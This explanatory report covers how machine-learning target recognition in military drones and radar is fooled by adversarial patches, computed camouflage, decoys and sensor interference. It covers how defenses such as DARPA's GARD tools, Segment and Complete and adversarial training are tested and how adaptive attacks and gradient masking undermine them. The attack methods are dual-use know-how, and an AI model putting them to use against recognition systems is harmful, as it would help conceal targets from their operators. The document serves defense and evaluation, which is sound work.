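# Defending military AI against deception: robust training, sensor fusion and red teaming

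## What is being defended, and what does an attack look like?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data, such as vehicles in a drone's video, ships in a radar image or people in a thermal camera's view. Most current versions use machine learning. Instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like, engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Software of this general kind now informs decisions about force. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military has used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems.

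An army whose enemy relies on such software has reason to fool it. In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian army trucks painted, wheels included, with bold white stripes and leaf-like swirls. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) links the paint to Ukrainian drones with onboard machine vision, and compares it to the patterns the Royal Navy painted on its ships in 1917 to confuse submarine crews looking through periscopes. It is not yet known whether the truck paint works. Judging it, or any defense against it, requires understanding how the software gets from an image of the truck to a decision.

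### One image, from scene to decision

A drone flies over an enemy truck parked beside a wood. The enemy has the most freedom at the first stage, when light comes off the truck. The crew can repaint the truck, lay a printed pattern on or beside it, or set up a dummy truck in the next clearing.

The drone's sensor then turns the light into numbers. An enemy can interfere here too, by shining a strong light into the lens or, if the sensor is a radar, sending it false echoes. Bad weather causes some of the same damage. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) applied simulated weather and lighting changes to aerial images of ordinary cars. Even without any attack, their detector's score fell from 56 to 34 out of 100.

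Software then preprocesses the frame by correcting the colours and cropping or shrinking it to the fixed size that the network accepts, which was 256 by 256 pixels in Woo and Lee's case. Shrinking discards fine detail, which makes small targets harder to recognise but also tends to wipe out any attack that depends on that detail.

The prepared image goes to an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a class and a confidence score. The detector first produces many candidate boxes. It drops those below a confidence threshold, then keeps only the most confident box where several overlap (non-maximum suppression). In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) put the usual threshold at around 0.5. They argue that attacking confidence alone often works poorly, because the part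 of the network that places the boxes still works and later steps can recover the detection. Their patch therefore targets confidence, box position and the overlap step together.

A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a truck missed in one frame and found in the next is still treated as the same truck. This helps the defender somewhat, since a pattern that works from a single angle will fail as the drone moves. But the tracker can't help if the detector misses the truck in every frame.

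The chain ends with a person at a screen or, in a drone that searches on its own, the guidance of a weapon. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented at a military conference, notes that detectors are often the first stage of such a chain. The operator may never notice a truck that the first stage misses. This helps explain the striped trucks, which are far more conspicuous to a human eye than green ones. Newdick presumes that the paint is meant for the drone's autonomous search, before any person looks.

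An enemy could also corrupt the training data or the software. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as poisoning, as distinct from evasion, the deception of a finished model. Evasion requires no access to the other side's computers, and most of the open research on camouflage and patches concerns it. SABER, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, targets the whole pipeline.

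### Why a model fails where a person would not

No soldier would take a striped truck for anything but a truck. A model can, and for two rather different reasons.

One way to deceive a vision model is to show it something unfamiliar. Todd Humphreys, of the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may not recognize one. Such a truck is "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of images from which the model learned. In an older example, Russian ground crews began laying old tires on bombers' wings in about August 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that the tires make it hard for many vision models to identify the aircraft as a plane. People can design this sort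 of deception without a computer, but they can't be sure beforehand that it will work.

The other reason lies in what the model learned from its training images. Training rewards any regularity that separates trucks from non-trucks, whether or not a person would notice it. NIST suggests that models' reliance on such "non-robust features", which do not line up with human perception, may explain the whole phenomenon. An attacker who can find these features can change them without altering anything a person uses to recognize a truck.

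A toy calculation shows how little change this can take. Suppose that a model's score for "truck" is a weighted sum of the brightness of 65,536 pixels (a grey image of 256 by 256), that brightness runs from 0 to 1, and that each weight has a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. Altering one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.00001. Altering every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the score, moves it by 65,536 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.66. A score of 0.9 would fall to 0.24, and a person would not notice the change to the image. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by less than 0.003, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes to any one image they behave enough like a weighted sum for the same arithmetic to apply. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random noise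 and still fail when someone deliberately chooses a small change.

### The attack as a search

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model errs. Finding one is a search problem. Write *s*(*x*) for the model's score on an image *x*, and *A*(*x*) for the set of altered images that the attacker could actually bring about. The attacker then wants

$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} s(x')$$

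which is to say, the permitted image with the lowest score. With access to the network's internals, the attacker can compute which small change lowers the score fastest, make it, and repeat. A pattern for the real world has a harder job, because the drone may come from any side and in any light. The search then minimizes the average score over many simulated views. It may find a worse optimum for each single view, and that is the price of a pattern that survives a change of angle.

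The main kinds of attack differ mostly in the limit *A*. In the classic laboratory attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but each only slightly. This is the best-studied case and probably the least relevant to military use, since an enemy who can edit the pixels has already broken into the system. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, confined to one area, that makes a model miss or misclassify an object. Within that area, the pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker wants. Adversarial camouflage is a pattern computed to defeat a model that covers most of an object or person. Ordinary camouflage isn't computed this way and, as far as anyone outside Russia can tell, neither were the patterns on the zebra trucks.

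The other two kinds of attack, decoys and sensor interference, need no such search. A decoy is a false target built to look real to one or more sensors. It leaves the true target unchanged and draws the enemy's attention, or missiles, away from it. How well it works depends on what it reflects and emits in each sensor band. Sensor interference corrupts the measurement without changing any of the objects being measured. A defense against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. For example, a filter that detects printed patches does not help against a good dummy tank.

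### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but says such attacks are studied to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may still be able to submit images and see the answers. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to fool a classifier. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For instance, the attacker may know the network's design but not its trained values.

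Few armies can query the enemy's targeting software a thousand times, but they can build an attack on their own model and hope it works on the enemy's. Attacks built on one model often succeed against another, which is called transfer, apparently because networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. An army that recovers a crashed drone with its computer intact might not need transfer. Keeping the model secret therefore helps the defender, but it is not a reliable defense.

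An attacker's knowledge of the defense matters as much as knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense. If a defender blurs every image to smear out patches, a patch made without accounting for the blur may well fail. An adaptive attacker searches for a patch that still works after blurring. According to NIST, researchers in the field have a history of publishing defenses tested against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then break. When a defense does well in a test, it is therefore important to ask whether the attacker knew about the defense.

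Real attackers do not always use mathematical optimization. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers reviewed 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without running any optimization. Putting tires on a bomber is a similarly simple method.

### How tests keep score

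In a small invented test that illustrates the measures, a set of images contains five trucks. On the unaltered images, the detector finds four of them and reports one false alarm. When each truck carries a patch, the detector finds only one truck and reports it with less confidence than the same false alarm.

| | Unaltered images | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks found | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% (clean) | 20% (robust) |
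| Average precision | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Attack success rate | – | 75% or 80% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs under a specified attack. The attack must be specified because the 20% figure is for this patch, and a more effective patch might reduce it to zero.

Average precision (AP) is a standard score for object detectors that takes false alarms into account. It runs from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and higher is better. To calculate it, we rank the boxes by confidence and, at each one that matches a real truck, record the share of boxes so far that were right. AP is the sum of these shares divided by the number of real trucks. With five real trucks, if the false alarm ranks fourth on the unaltered images, the shares are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, and AP is 3.8 / 5 = 0.76. Under attack, the false alarm ranks first and the surviving truck second, so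 the only share is 1/2 and AP is 0.10. Published variants average differently, and "mAP" is the mean AP over object classes.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. The table has two values because ASR can be counted in two ways. The patches hid three of the four trucks that the detector had found before, or 75%. The detector now misses four of all five trucks, or 80%, but that count includes one truck it had already missed without the patches.

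An attack's reported success rate can also mislead, because it depends on what counts as a detection. A detector's box counts only if it overlaps the target's true position closely enough, and researchers choose how much overlap to require. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an older clothing pattern against a common detector, Faster R-CNN, under two overlap requirements. The pattern's success rate was 8% when almost any overlap counted, and 62% when the box and the true outline had to share at least half of their combined area.

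### What recent attacks achieve

Woo and Lee's experiment is among the more useful ones for a military reader because they printed their patches, put them on and around real cars, and filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The attack was white-box, on YOLOv3, which they concede is not the most recent detector. On the computer, a patch on the car's roof cut mAP from 56 to 6. A random pattern in the same place cut it to 20, so covering part of the car accounted for much of the drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimized pattern. Their confidence figures (a 73% reduction, against 29% for the random pattern) support this better than their mAP figures do. Outdoors, the results varied widely: the detector's confidence in cars with the roof patch was 20 to 34% of normal from the lower height, and 21 to 75% from the drone at 60 metres. The patch arrangement that cut confidence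 most on the computer was not the most effective one outdoors.

The Fraunhofer and Karlsruhe researchers computed patterns in the style of military splinter camouflage and laid them over the clothes of rendered people. A person detector's average precision (AP) was 0.70 with a random pattern in the same colours and 0.26 with the computed one. Patterns built on one version of the YOLO detector also lowered AP on other versions, by 0.18 to 0.51. The researchers ran all the tests on a computer and explicitly claim no physical stealth.

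Yan, Liu and colleagues, whose clothing patterns are meant to defeat drones, found transfer between detectors even more erratic. Patterns built against Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that model in 93% of digital trials and from seven other detectors in 40 to 96%. Patterns built against YOLOv8 hid the wearer from that model in 67% of trials, from Mask R-CNN, which is from a different family of detectors, in 79%, and from YOLOv9, which is from the same family, in only 14%. An attacker without access to the enemy's model could not know in advance whether a pattern would usually work against it or usually fail.

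Physical tests of whole-object camouflage also show high success rates, but in small or artificial set-ups. In *AdvTiles* (2026), people wearing computed camouflage evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) used a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle and reached 66 to 73%, less than in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for a toy-sized printed car in front of projected scenery, with so few images that the researchers thought average precision (AP) was unreliable.

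None of these detectors is a weapon system. Armed forces classify most tests of their own recognition software, so published studies mostly use civilian detectors, often with public weights, trained on everyday photographs. It is hard to say whether a fielded system would be easier or harder to fool. It may have better training data and a second sensor, which would make it harder to fool, but it may also have to run a small model on a cheap drone's computer, which could make it easier. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails. The open results are good evidence that a mechanism exists and of whether a given defense blocks it, but they do not show how often a painted truck would escape detection by a particular drone.

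## How is a defense tested, and what did DARPA's GARD program contribute?

A defense is harder to measure than an attack, because one success proves that an attack can work, while a defense has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Testers can't rely on random inputs, because an enemy does not choose inputs at random.

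### A sound test, step by step

The tester first writes a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a vehicle detector, the attacker might want to hide a truck, have a copy of the detector, and be able to cover one square metre of the truck's roof with any pattern. Without such limits the test means little, since an attacker who can do anything can cover the whole truck with a tarpaulin. An attack that goes outside the limits may show that they were unrealistic, but it does not refute the defense.

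Next, the tester tells the attacker how the defense works. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the method, and they keep only a key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defense if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. For example, the secret can be a new random choice for every image.

The tester then has to design an attack for this particular defense, because standard attacks with default settings were tuned against older ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker should start once the defense is completely specified, and should adapt the attack to any later change in the defense. For the thirteen defenses attacked in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the researchers read each paper for reasons why the defense might still fail,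 studied its source code, and based their attacks on the weaknesses they suspected. A tester who runs several attacks should count an image as a success for the defense only if it survives all of them. For example, if two attacks each fool a detector on a different half of the images, its robust accuracy is zero, not 50%.

Testers also need to check the attack, because a weak one makes any defense look good. A larger patch, more computing time or more knowledge of the network should never make an attacker less successful, since the attacker doesn't have to use them. If the model's accuracy rises when the attacker gets any of these, the attack is weaker than it could be, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

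Finally, the tester reports clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. A filter that blacked out every frame would defeat every patch.

### Gradient masking

A defense can pass a careless test without making the model any harder to fool. Gradient masking is the typical case. It flattens or scrambles the gradient, the set of slopes that a white-box attacker follows to lower the score, but doesn't fix the model's mistakes.

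Suppose the defender of the previous section's toy model, with its 65,536 pixels and weights of 0.001, rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before scoring the image. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, because the rounded value stays the same. The slope is then zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in and stops, which makes the defense look perfect.

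But the attacker can ignore the rounding and shift every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that worked on the undefended model. If brightness values are evenly spread, about one pixel in ten crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 0.1. The score falls by 65,536 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.66, the same drop as without the defense.

The same trick works on real detectors. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) tested JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, as a defense for the detector Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs. Against patches made without regard to the compression, the defended detector's mAP was 37 out of 100, compared with 14 for an undefended detector. When the researchers computed new patches as though the compression left the image unchanged, the defended detector's mAP fell to 18.

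An attacker can also get around masking by estimating the slopes from the model's answers to queries, or by minimizing a different quantity in the search. A black-box attack doing better than a white-box one is therefore a bad sign, because it means the white-box attack missed a weakness despite having more information.

### What GARD set out to do

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticized researchers for designing defenses against specific attacks chosen in advance, which failed against any others. DARPA wanted defenses that would cover all the attacks possible in a given situation. Hava Siegelmann, then the program manager, offered the immune system as a model.

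DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, planned four years of work in two technical areas. Teams in the first would develop theory and defenses, and a single team in the second would build a testbed. No organization could work in both areas, so none would test its own defenses. A government evaluator would devise the test scenarios, each with its own threat model and limits on attack and defense. At least one scenario in each phase would take place in the physical world. The scenarios would get harder, moving from one sensor to several and then to different types of sensor, with white-box attackers added in the last phase.

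DARPA also set numerical goals. Let *N* be a model's accuracy with no attack, *P* its accuracy under attack with no defense, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new defense. The main score was

$$\frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

or the share of the lost accuracy that the defense wins back. For images, the goal rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The score is only as good as the attack behind it, for the reasons given above.

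GARD was to rely exclusively on published attacks, and its research teams were not to develop new ones. This rule fits badly with adaptive testing. Carlini and colleagues, writing in the same month, considered tests against non-adaptive attacks of very limited use. However, the testbed team could adapt published attacks to a scenario, and Liu and colleagues, whom GARD funded, did build attacks on their own defense, so the practice may have been better than the rule. DARPA also excluded military systems and datasets on the grounds that GARD was basic research, and the program's public results come from civilian models.

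Bruce Draper took over as GARD's program manager shortly before the work began. In an interview for Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, he said the program had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, and companies did most of the work on testing.

### The tools

DARPA (2021) publicly released four sets of tools and data created by Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.

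The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of ready-made attacks and defenses for people who build models. IBM started it outside GARD. It covers evasion, poisoning, model theft through queries, and attacks on the privacy of training data, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. GARD "made it better", Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

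Armory is a testbed for people evaluating models they may not have built. It runs a defense through a fixed scenario, with attacks largely from ART, so that another laboratory can repeat the test.

Google's self-study materials are exercises built around "test dummies", defenses that use a common idea and are known to be broken. The student's task is to evaluate them properly and find the fault. These materials may be the most useful of the four for adaptive testing, because building an attack for a new defense takes skill that a library of old attacks can't provide.

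Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) built *APRICOT*, a set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches. They generated 60 patches, each to fool one of three object detectors, printed them about 25 centimetres across, and had 20 volunteers photograph them in public places with their phones. The patches are meant to make a detector report something that is not there, such as a person or a suitcase, so they are closer to decoys than to camouflage. When pasted into images on a computer, they made the detector they were built for report the intended object in 23 to 50% of cases, compared with 3 to 17% in the photographs. Size probably explains part of the drop, because a patch filled about 2% of a typical photograph but 5 to 25% of the digital images.

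Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector that found the patches with an average precision (AP) of 0.94. A version trained on squares and circles of random noise did equally well, so the detector had evidently learned to spot bright, busy shapes. The researchers warn that an attacker could evade it with more natural colours and textures.

### How good were the defenses?

GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for it that year and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*, lists the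 tools but no scores against the 0.95 goal, though the published papers allow a partial check.

Liu and colleagues' own defense, Segment and Complete (SAC), first uses a small network to mark the pixels that look like part of a patch. It then assumes that the patch is square and extends the marks to cover every square that matches them closely enough. Finally, it blacks out the covered area and passes the image to an ordinary detector, which needs no retraining. The table shows mAP for Faster R-CNN on xView, a public set of overhead images, with a 100-by-100-pixel patch placed at random in each image.

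| Defense | No attack | Attacker ignores the defense | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Smoothing the whole image | 21.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Smoothing busy areas (LGS) | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| SAC | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

The older filters reduced accuracy on clean images and recovered almost none of the accuracy lost to an adaptive attack. SAC did not reduce the detector's performance on clean images and preserved most of it under attack, so "state of the art" was a fair description in 2021. On DARPA's main score, with mAP in place of accuracy, SAC gets (22.1 − 5.3) / (27.2 − 5.3), or 0.77. The same calculation for everyday photographs gives 0.86. Both scores meet the second-phase goal but not the final one.

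In the same paper, though, Liu and colleagues also tested fainter patches, whose pixels could differ only slightly from the original image, and SAC did worse as the patches became harder to see. An attacker who can print any pattern could choose a faint one, so the unrestricted attack in the table was probably not the strongest available, and 22.1 is probably too high.

The test on real photographs was small. Liu and colleagues used APRICOT's development set, which has 138 photographs of six patches, and report that SAC cut the attack success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs). *PAD* (2024) presents a later defense that reached 2.27% on the same set, a difference from SAC of less than one photograph. Because APRICOT is a fixed set of photographs with patches from 2019, it can't test either defense against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to beat that defense.

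Outside researchers have since tested SAC under harder conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared patch defenses on images of pedestrians, using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Average precision (AP) for people was 31 out of 100 with no defense, 61 with SAC and 77 with NutNet, a defense from 2024. SAC was the fastest, which matters on a drone. But LGS, which had done badly in Liu and colleagues' tests, scored 72, so the ranking of defenses evidently depends a good deal on who chooses the patches. These patches targeted only the detectors. Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks, which target the defense as well, could substantially bypass existing defenses. Defenses that used complex or randomized models, or relied on properties common to all patches, held up relatively well.

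In their comparison, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet best protected the detector. A developer who reports only how many patches a defense locates has therefore not shown that the detector still finds the target.

Turek's phrase is accurate if it means that GARD's researchers improved on what existed when they started. It does not mean that their defenses would stop an enemy who had studied them. In the Open Source Initiative interview, Draper doubted that a defense could be "perfect forever" and said that practice was ahead of theory. The designer of a defended detector has no equivalent to a cryptographer's estimate of how much security a longer key adds.

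### What became of the tools

The Pentagon has kept the testing tools. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists both ART and Armory. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes how IBM then worked with CDAO's testing program, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), on a version of ART aimed at drones and surveillance. The result, HEART, is a selection of ART's methods for Defense Department testers, and *Introduction to HEART* mentions an application for users who write little code. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* page, which uses the department's newer name, Department of War, still presents JATIC as an active program.

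Armory appears less active in public. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes a simpler package that replaced the original, funded by DARPA and a JATIC contract. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists the last code change in July 2025 and only 18 users who had bookmarked the project. Draper had hoped for an active international community that would continue without DARPA. However, the bookmark count is weak evidence because it would not include military testers.

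DARPA treats the problem as unsolved. In March 2025, Bastian told prospective contractors that military red teams had no adequate tools for testing AI in the field (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). In *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda published in June, DARPA asks universities for defenses that still work against adaptive adversaries, and for common measures of performance under adaptive attack to replace ad hoc evaluations. AI Forge focuses more on large general-purpose models and AI agents than on target recognition, but the request is similar to the one DARPA made when it launched GARD seven years earlier.

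## Does training on attacks make target recognition robust, and at what cost?

Segment and Complete and the older filters clean up the image, whereas adversarial training changes the detector itself. During training, developers alter images to fool the model, then train it on those images with the correct labels so that it learns to recognise a truck despite the alteration. An adaptive attacker then has no separate filter to work around.

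### The min-max problem

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a paper on recognising vehicles and ships in radar images, write the problem in its usual form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\; \max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\big)$$

Here *θ* is all the adjustable numbers in the network, and *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the network with those numbers. *D* is the training set, *x* an image in it and *y* the correct label. 𝔼 is the average over the training set. *B*(*x*, *ε*) is the set of images in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*, and *x̃* is one of those images. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.

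The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted alteration that gives the network the largest loss. The developer then chooses *θ* to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. When *ε* = 0, the attacker can change nothing and the formula describes ordinary training.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real network, so developers alternate between the two parts. They run the white-box search from the first section on a batch of images, changing the pixels in small steps to raise the loss and pulling back any pixel that has changed by more than *ε*. Wickramasinghe and colleagues take ten such steps. The developers then update *θ* once, in the ordinary way, using the altered images with their original labels. They have to start the attack afresh for the next batch, because the network has changed and the old alterations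 may no longer fool it.

The toy model from the first section illustrates one reason to expect robust models to do worse on clean images. The worst change of 0.01 per pixel lowered the model's score by 0.66, which is *ε* times the total size of its weights (0.001 for each of 65,536 pixels). Training can reduce this loss only by shrinking that total. A model that used only the 1,000 most informative pixels, with weights of 0.01, would lose 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1, but it would ignore whatever the other 64,536 pixels could add.

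### The cost in computing

Each step of the attack takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the slopes. Ten steps plus the final update take 11 pairs of passes, compared with one pair in ordinary training. An ordinary training run that takes a day would therefore take about 11 days with the attacks included, on the same hardware.

Adversarial training is practical for a small dataset. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one adversarial pass through 4,200 infrared images took about 307 seconds on a consumer graphics card, or 8.5 hours for the full hundred passes. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the network, and by carrying the alteration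 over from one update to the next instead of starting again. This brings the computation required close to that of ordinary training.

A robust model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that adversarial training often requires a larger network, which is a problem on a small drone or satellite. They therefore compressed their networks after training. One shrank from 228 to 12.5 megabytes, while its accuracy under attack fell only from 75.4% to 73.1%.

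### The cost in accuracy

Zhao and colleagues give the clearest before-and-after figures for infrared. They trained the detector YOLO-v8 on M³FD, a public set of driving scenes with six classes, including people, cars and trucks. Their attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The table shows mAP out of 100.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Blurred, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
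| Ordinary | 81.6 | 11.8 | 57.3 |
| Adversarial | 65.8 | 55.9 | 41.0 |
| Adversarial, modified network (SALC) | 71.2 | 61.3 | 43.9 |
| SALC with thermal knowledge | 73.9 | 69.9 | 52.4 |

Plain adversarial training recovered 44 points under attack but lost 16 on clean images and 16 on blurred ones. The loss on blurred images is more worrying for a drone, which encounters blur far more often than computed noise. As a rough guide, if mAP simply averaged over images, the adversarially trained detector would beat the ordinary one only if more than about 26% of the images were under attack, or about 12% for the version in the last row. But an enemy would choose which images to attack, presumably the ones that matter, so a defender might accept the loss even if attacks were rarer than this.

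The "thermal knowledge" in the last row is about which objects look brighter in an infrared image, where brightness depends on heat. Cars and people change in brightness between midday and dusk, but which of the two is brighter usually stays the same. Zhao and colleagues give more weight in training to images where the detector's boxes imply the wrong order, and to images where the order is normally stable. This increases training time by about 4%. They expect less benefit where the order is unstable, for example in extreme temperatures. The order might also be unstable for a truck that has stood all night with its engine off.

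The pattern also holds for EFLNet, a network designed for infrared. After ordinary training, it scored 88.1 on clean images and 6.4 under attack. The best version of adversarial training lowered the clean score to 82.6 but raised the score under attack to 66.1.

### Robust to which attack?

The inner maximum covers only the alterations in *B*, so if *B* contains faint noise over the whole image, training does not directly protect against a conspicuous pattern in one place. Zhao and colleagues attacked their best detector with infrared patches, using images of pedestrians that it had detected with high confidence before the attack. The patches succeeded 65.6% of the time, only about 6 percentage points less often than against SALC without the thermal knowledge. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* that printed clothing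 also defeated a person detector trained on faint noise.

Training on patches works better against patches. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), an infrared patch attack on the older detector YOLOv3 succeeded 86.2% of the time. Retraining the detector on images with these patches cut the rate to 28.2%, but a new patch computed against the retrained detector succeeded 36.9% of the time. The last figure is the better measure of the defense because the attack was adapted to it. It is less than half the original rate, but it reflects only one round of adaptation by one kind of attack.

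Li and colleagues found that a detector trained only on small patches did poorly against patterns covering a person's clothes. Doubling the patch size in training substantially reduced robustness. They suspect that larger patches hide too much of the person for the detector to learn from what remains. Their own method combines small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. A Faster R-CNN detector trained this way reached an AP of 60.2 and 56.4 out of 100 against two kinds of clothing with computed patterns that were not used in training. The first score was 29.7 points higher than that of the best earlier defense. Some robustness therefore does carry over to unfamiliar attacks, if the developer chooses the training attacks well.

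### Several rounds against the same enemy

In practice, the attacker and the defender would each keep adapting to the other. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated this at Fraunhofer IOSB in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, using the person detector YOLOv10 and everyday photographs. They computed a patch that hid people from the detector, retrained the detector with that patch in its training images, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated this for several rounds. During retraining, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. If too many people carried one, the detector might learn to treat the patch as part of a person and raise false alarms wherever a patch appeared.

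The researchers varied two things: how many new patches they made in each round, and whether they kept the old ones in training.

| New patches per round | Patches in retraining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One | Latest only | Poor in almost every round |
| Three | Latest only | Better against the latest patches, worse again against the previous round's |
| One | All so far | Later detectors improve and keep what they gained |
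| Three | All so far | The same, with higher AP overall |

AP on unaltered photographs fell only slightly, from 0.59 before the first round to about 0.58 afterwards, a far smaller loss than in the infrared tests. The loss was probably small because most people in the training images carried no patch, and those who did were still partly visible.

Results were worse under attack. Bayer and colleagues measured losses from a baseline AP of 0.52, obtained with plain grey patches of the same size, to exclude the effect of simply covering part of a person. In the first set-up, computed patches lowered AP by 0.10 on average, to about 0.42, and by 0.16 at worst, to about 0.36. Only about half of the people in the test images carried a patch, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

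Every retrained detector did better than the original against first-round patches. But patches from later rounds did more damage on average than first-round ones, because the researchers computed them against detectors that already resisted earlier patches.

The second set-up is the most instructive for people who maintain detectors. A detector retrained only on the newest patches got worse at handling the previous round's patches, and keeping all the old patches in training removed this problem. Making three patches per round also raised AP, even for the early detectors. This could mean that the detectors were more robust or that the patches were weaker, and the study's tests on other detectors do not clearly show which.

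Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches, because it restored only part of the lost performance. They don't know whether more rounds would eventually favour the attacker or the defender, and they warn that other settings might have produced stronger patches. Computing one patch took about 3.5 hours, so a round with three patches for training and four for testing took roughly a day on one machine before any retraining began.

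### Radar images and the shortage of data

In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested an undefended classifier on MSTAR, a public DARPA set of radar images of ground vehicles. Its accuracy fell from 90% on clean images to zero under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.005.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues adversarially trained three networks on the same dataset. They let the attacker change pixel brightness by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, which is roughly six times as much as in the other study if both teams used a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attacker took 10 steps in training and 20 in the test. The networks classified 92 to 98% of clean images correctly and 75 to 84% under attack. A buyer who compared only clean accuracy would have picked the network that scored 97.6% on clean images but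 75.7% under attack, over one that scored three points lower on clean images but 83.8% under attack.

For comparison, *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) reports that a filtering defense kept accuracy on MSTAR above 90% against weak attacks and above 60% against stronger ones.

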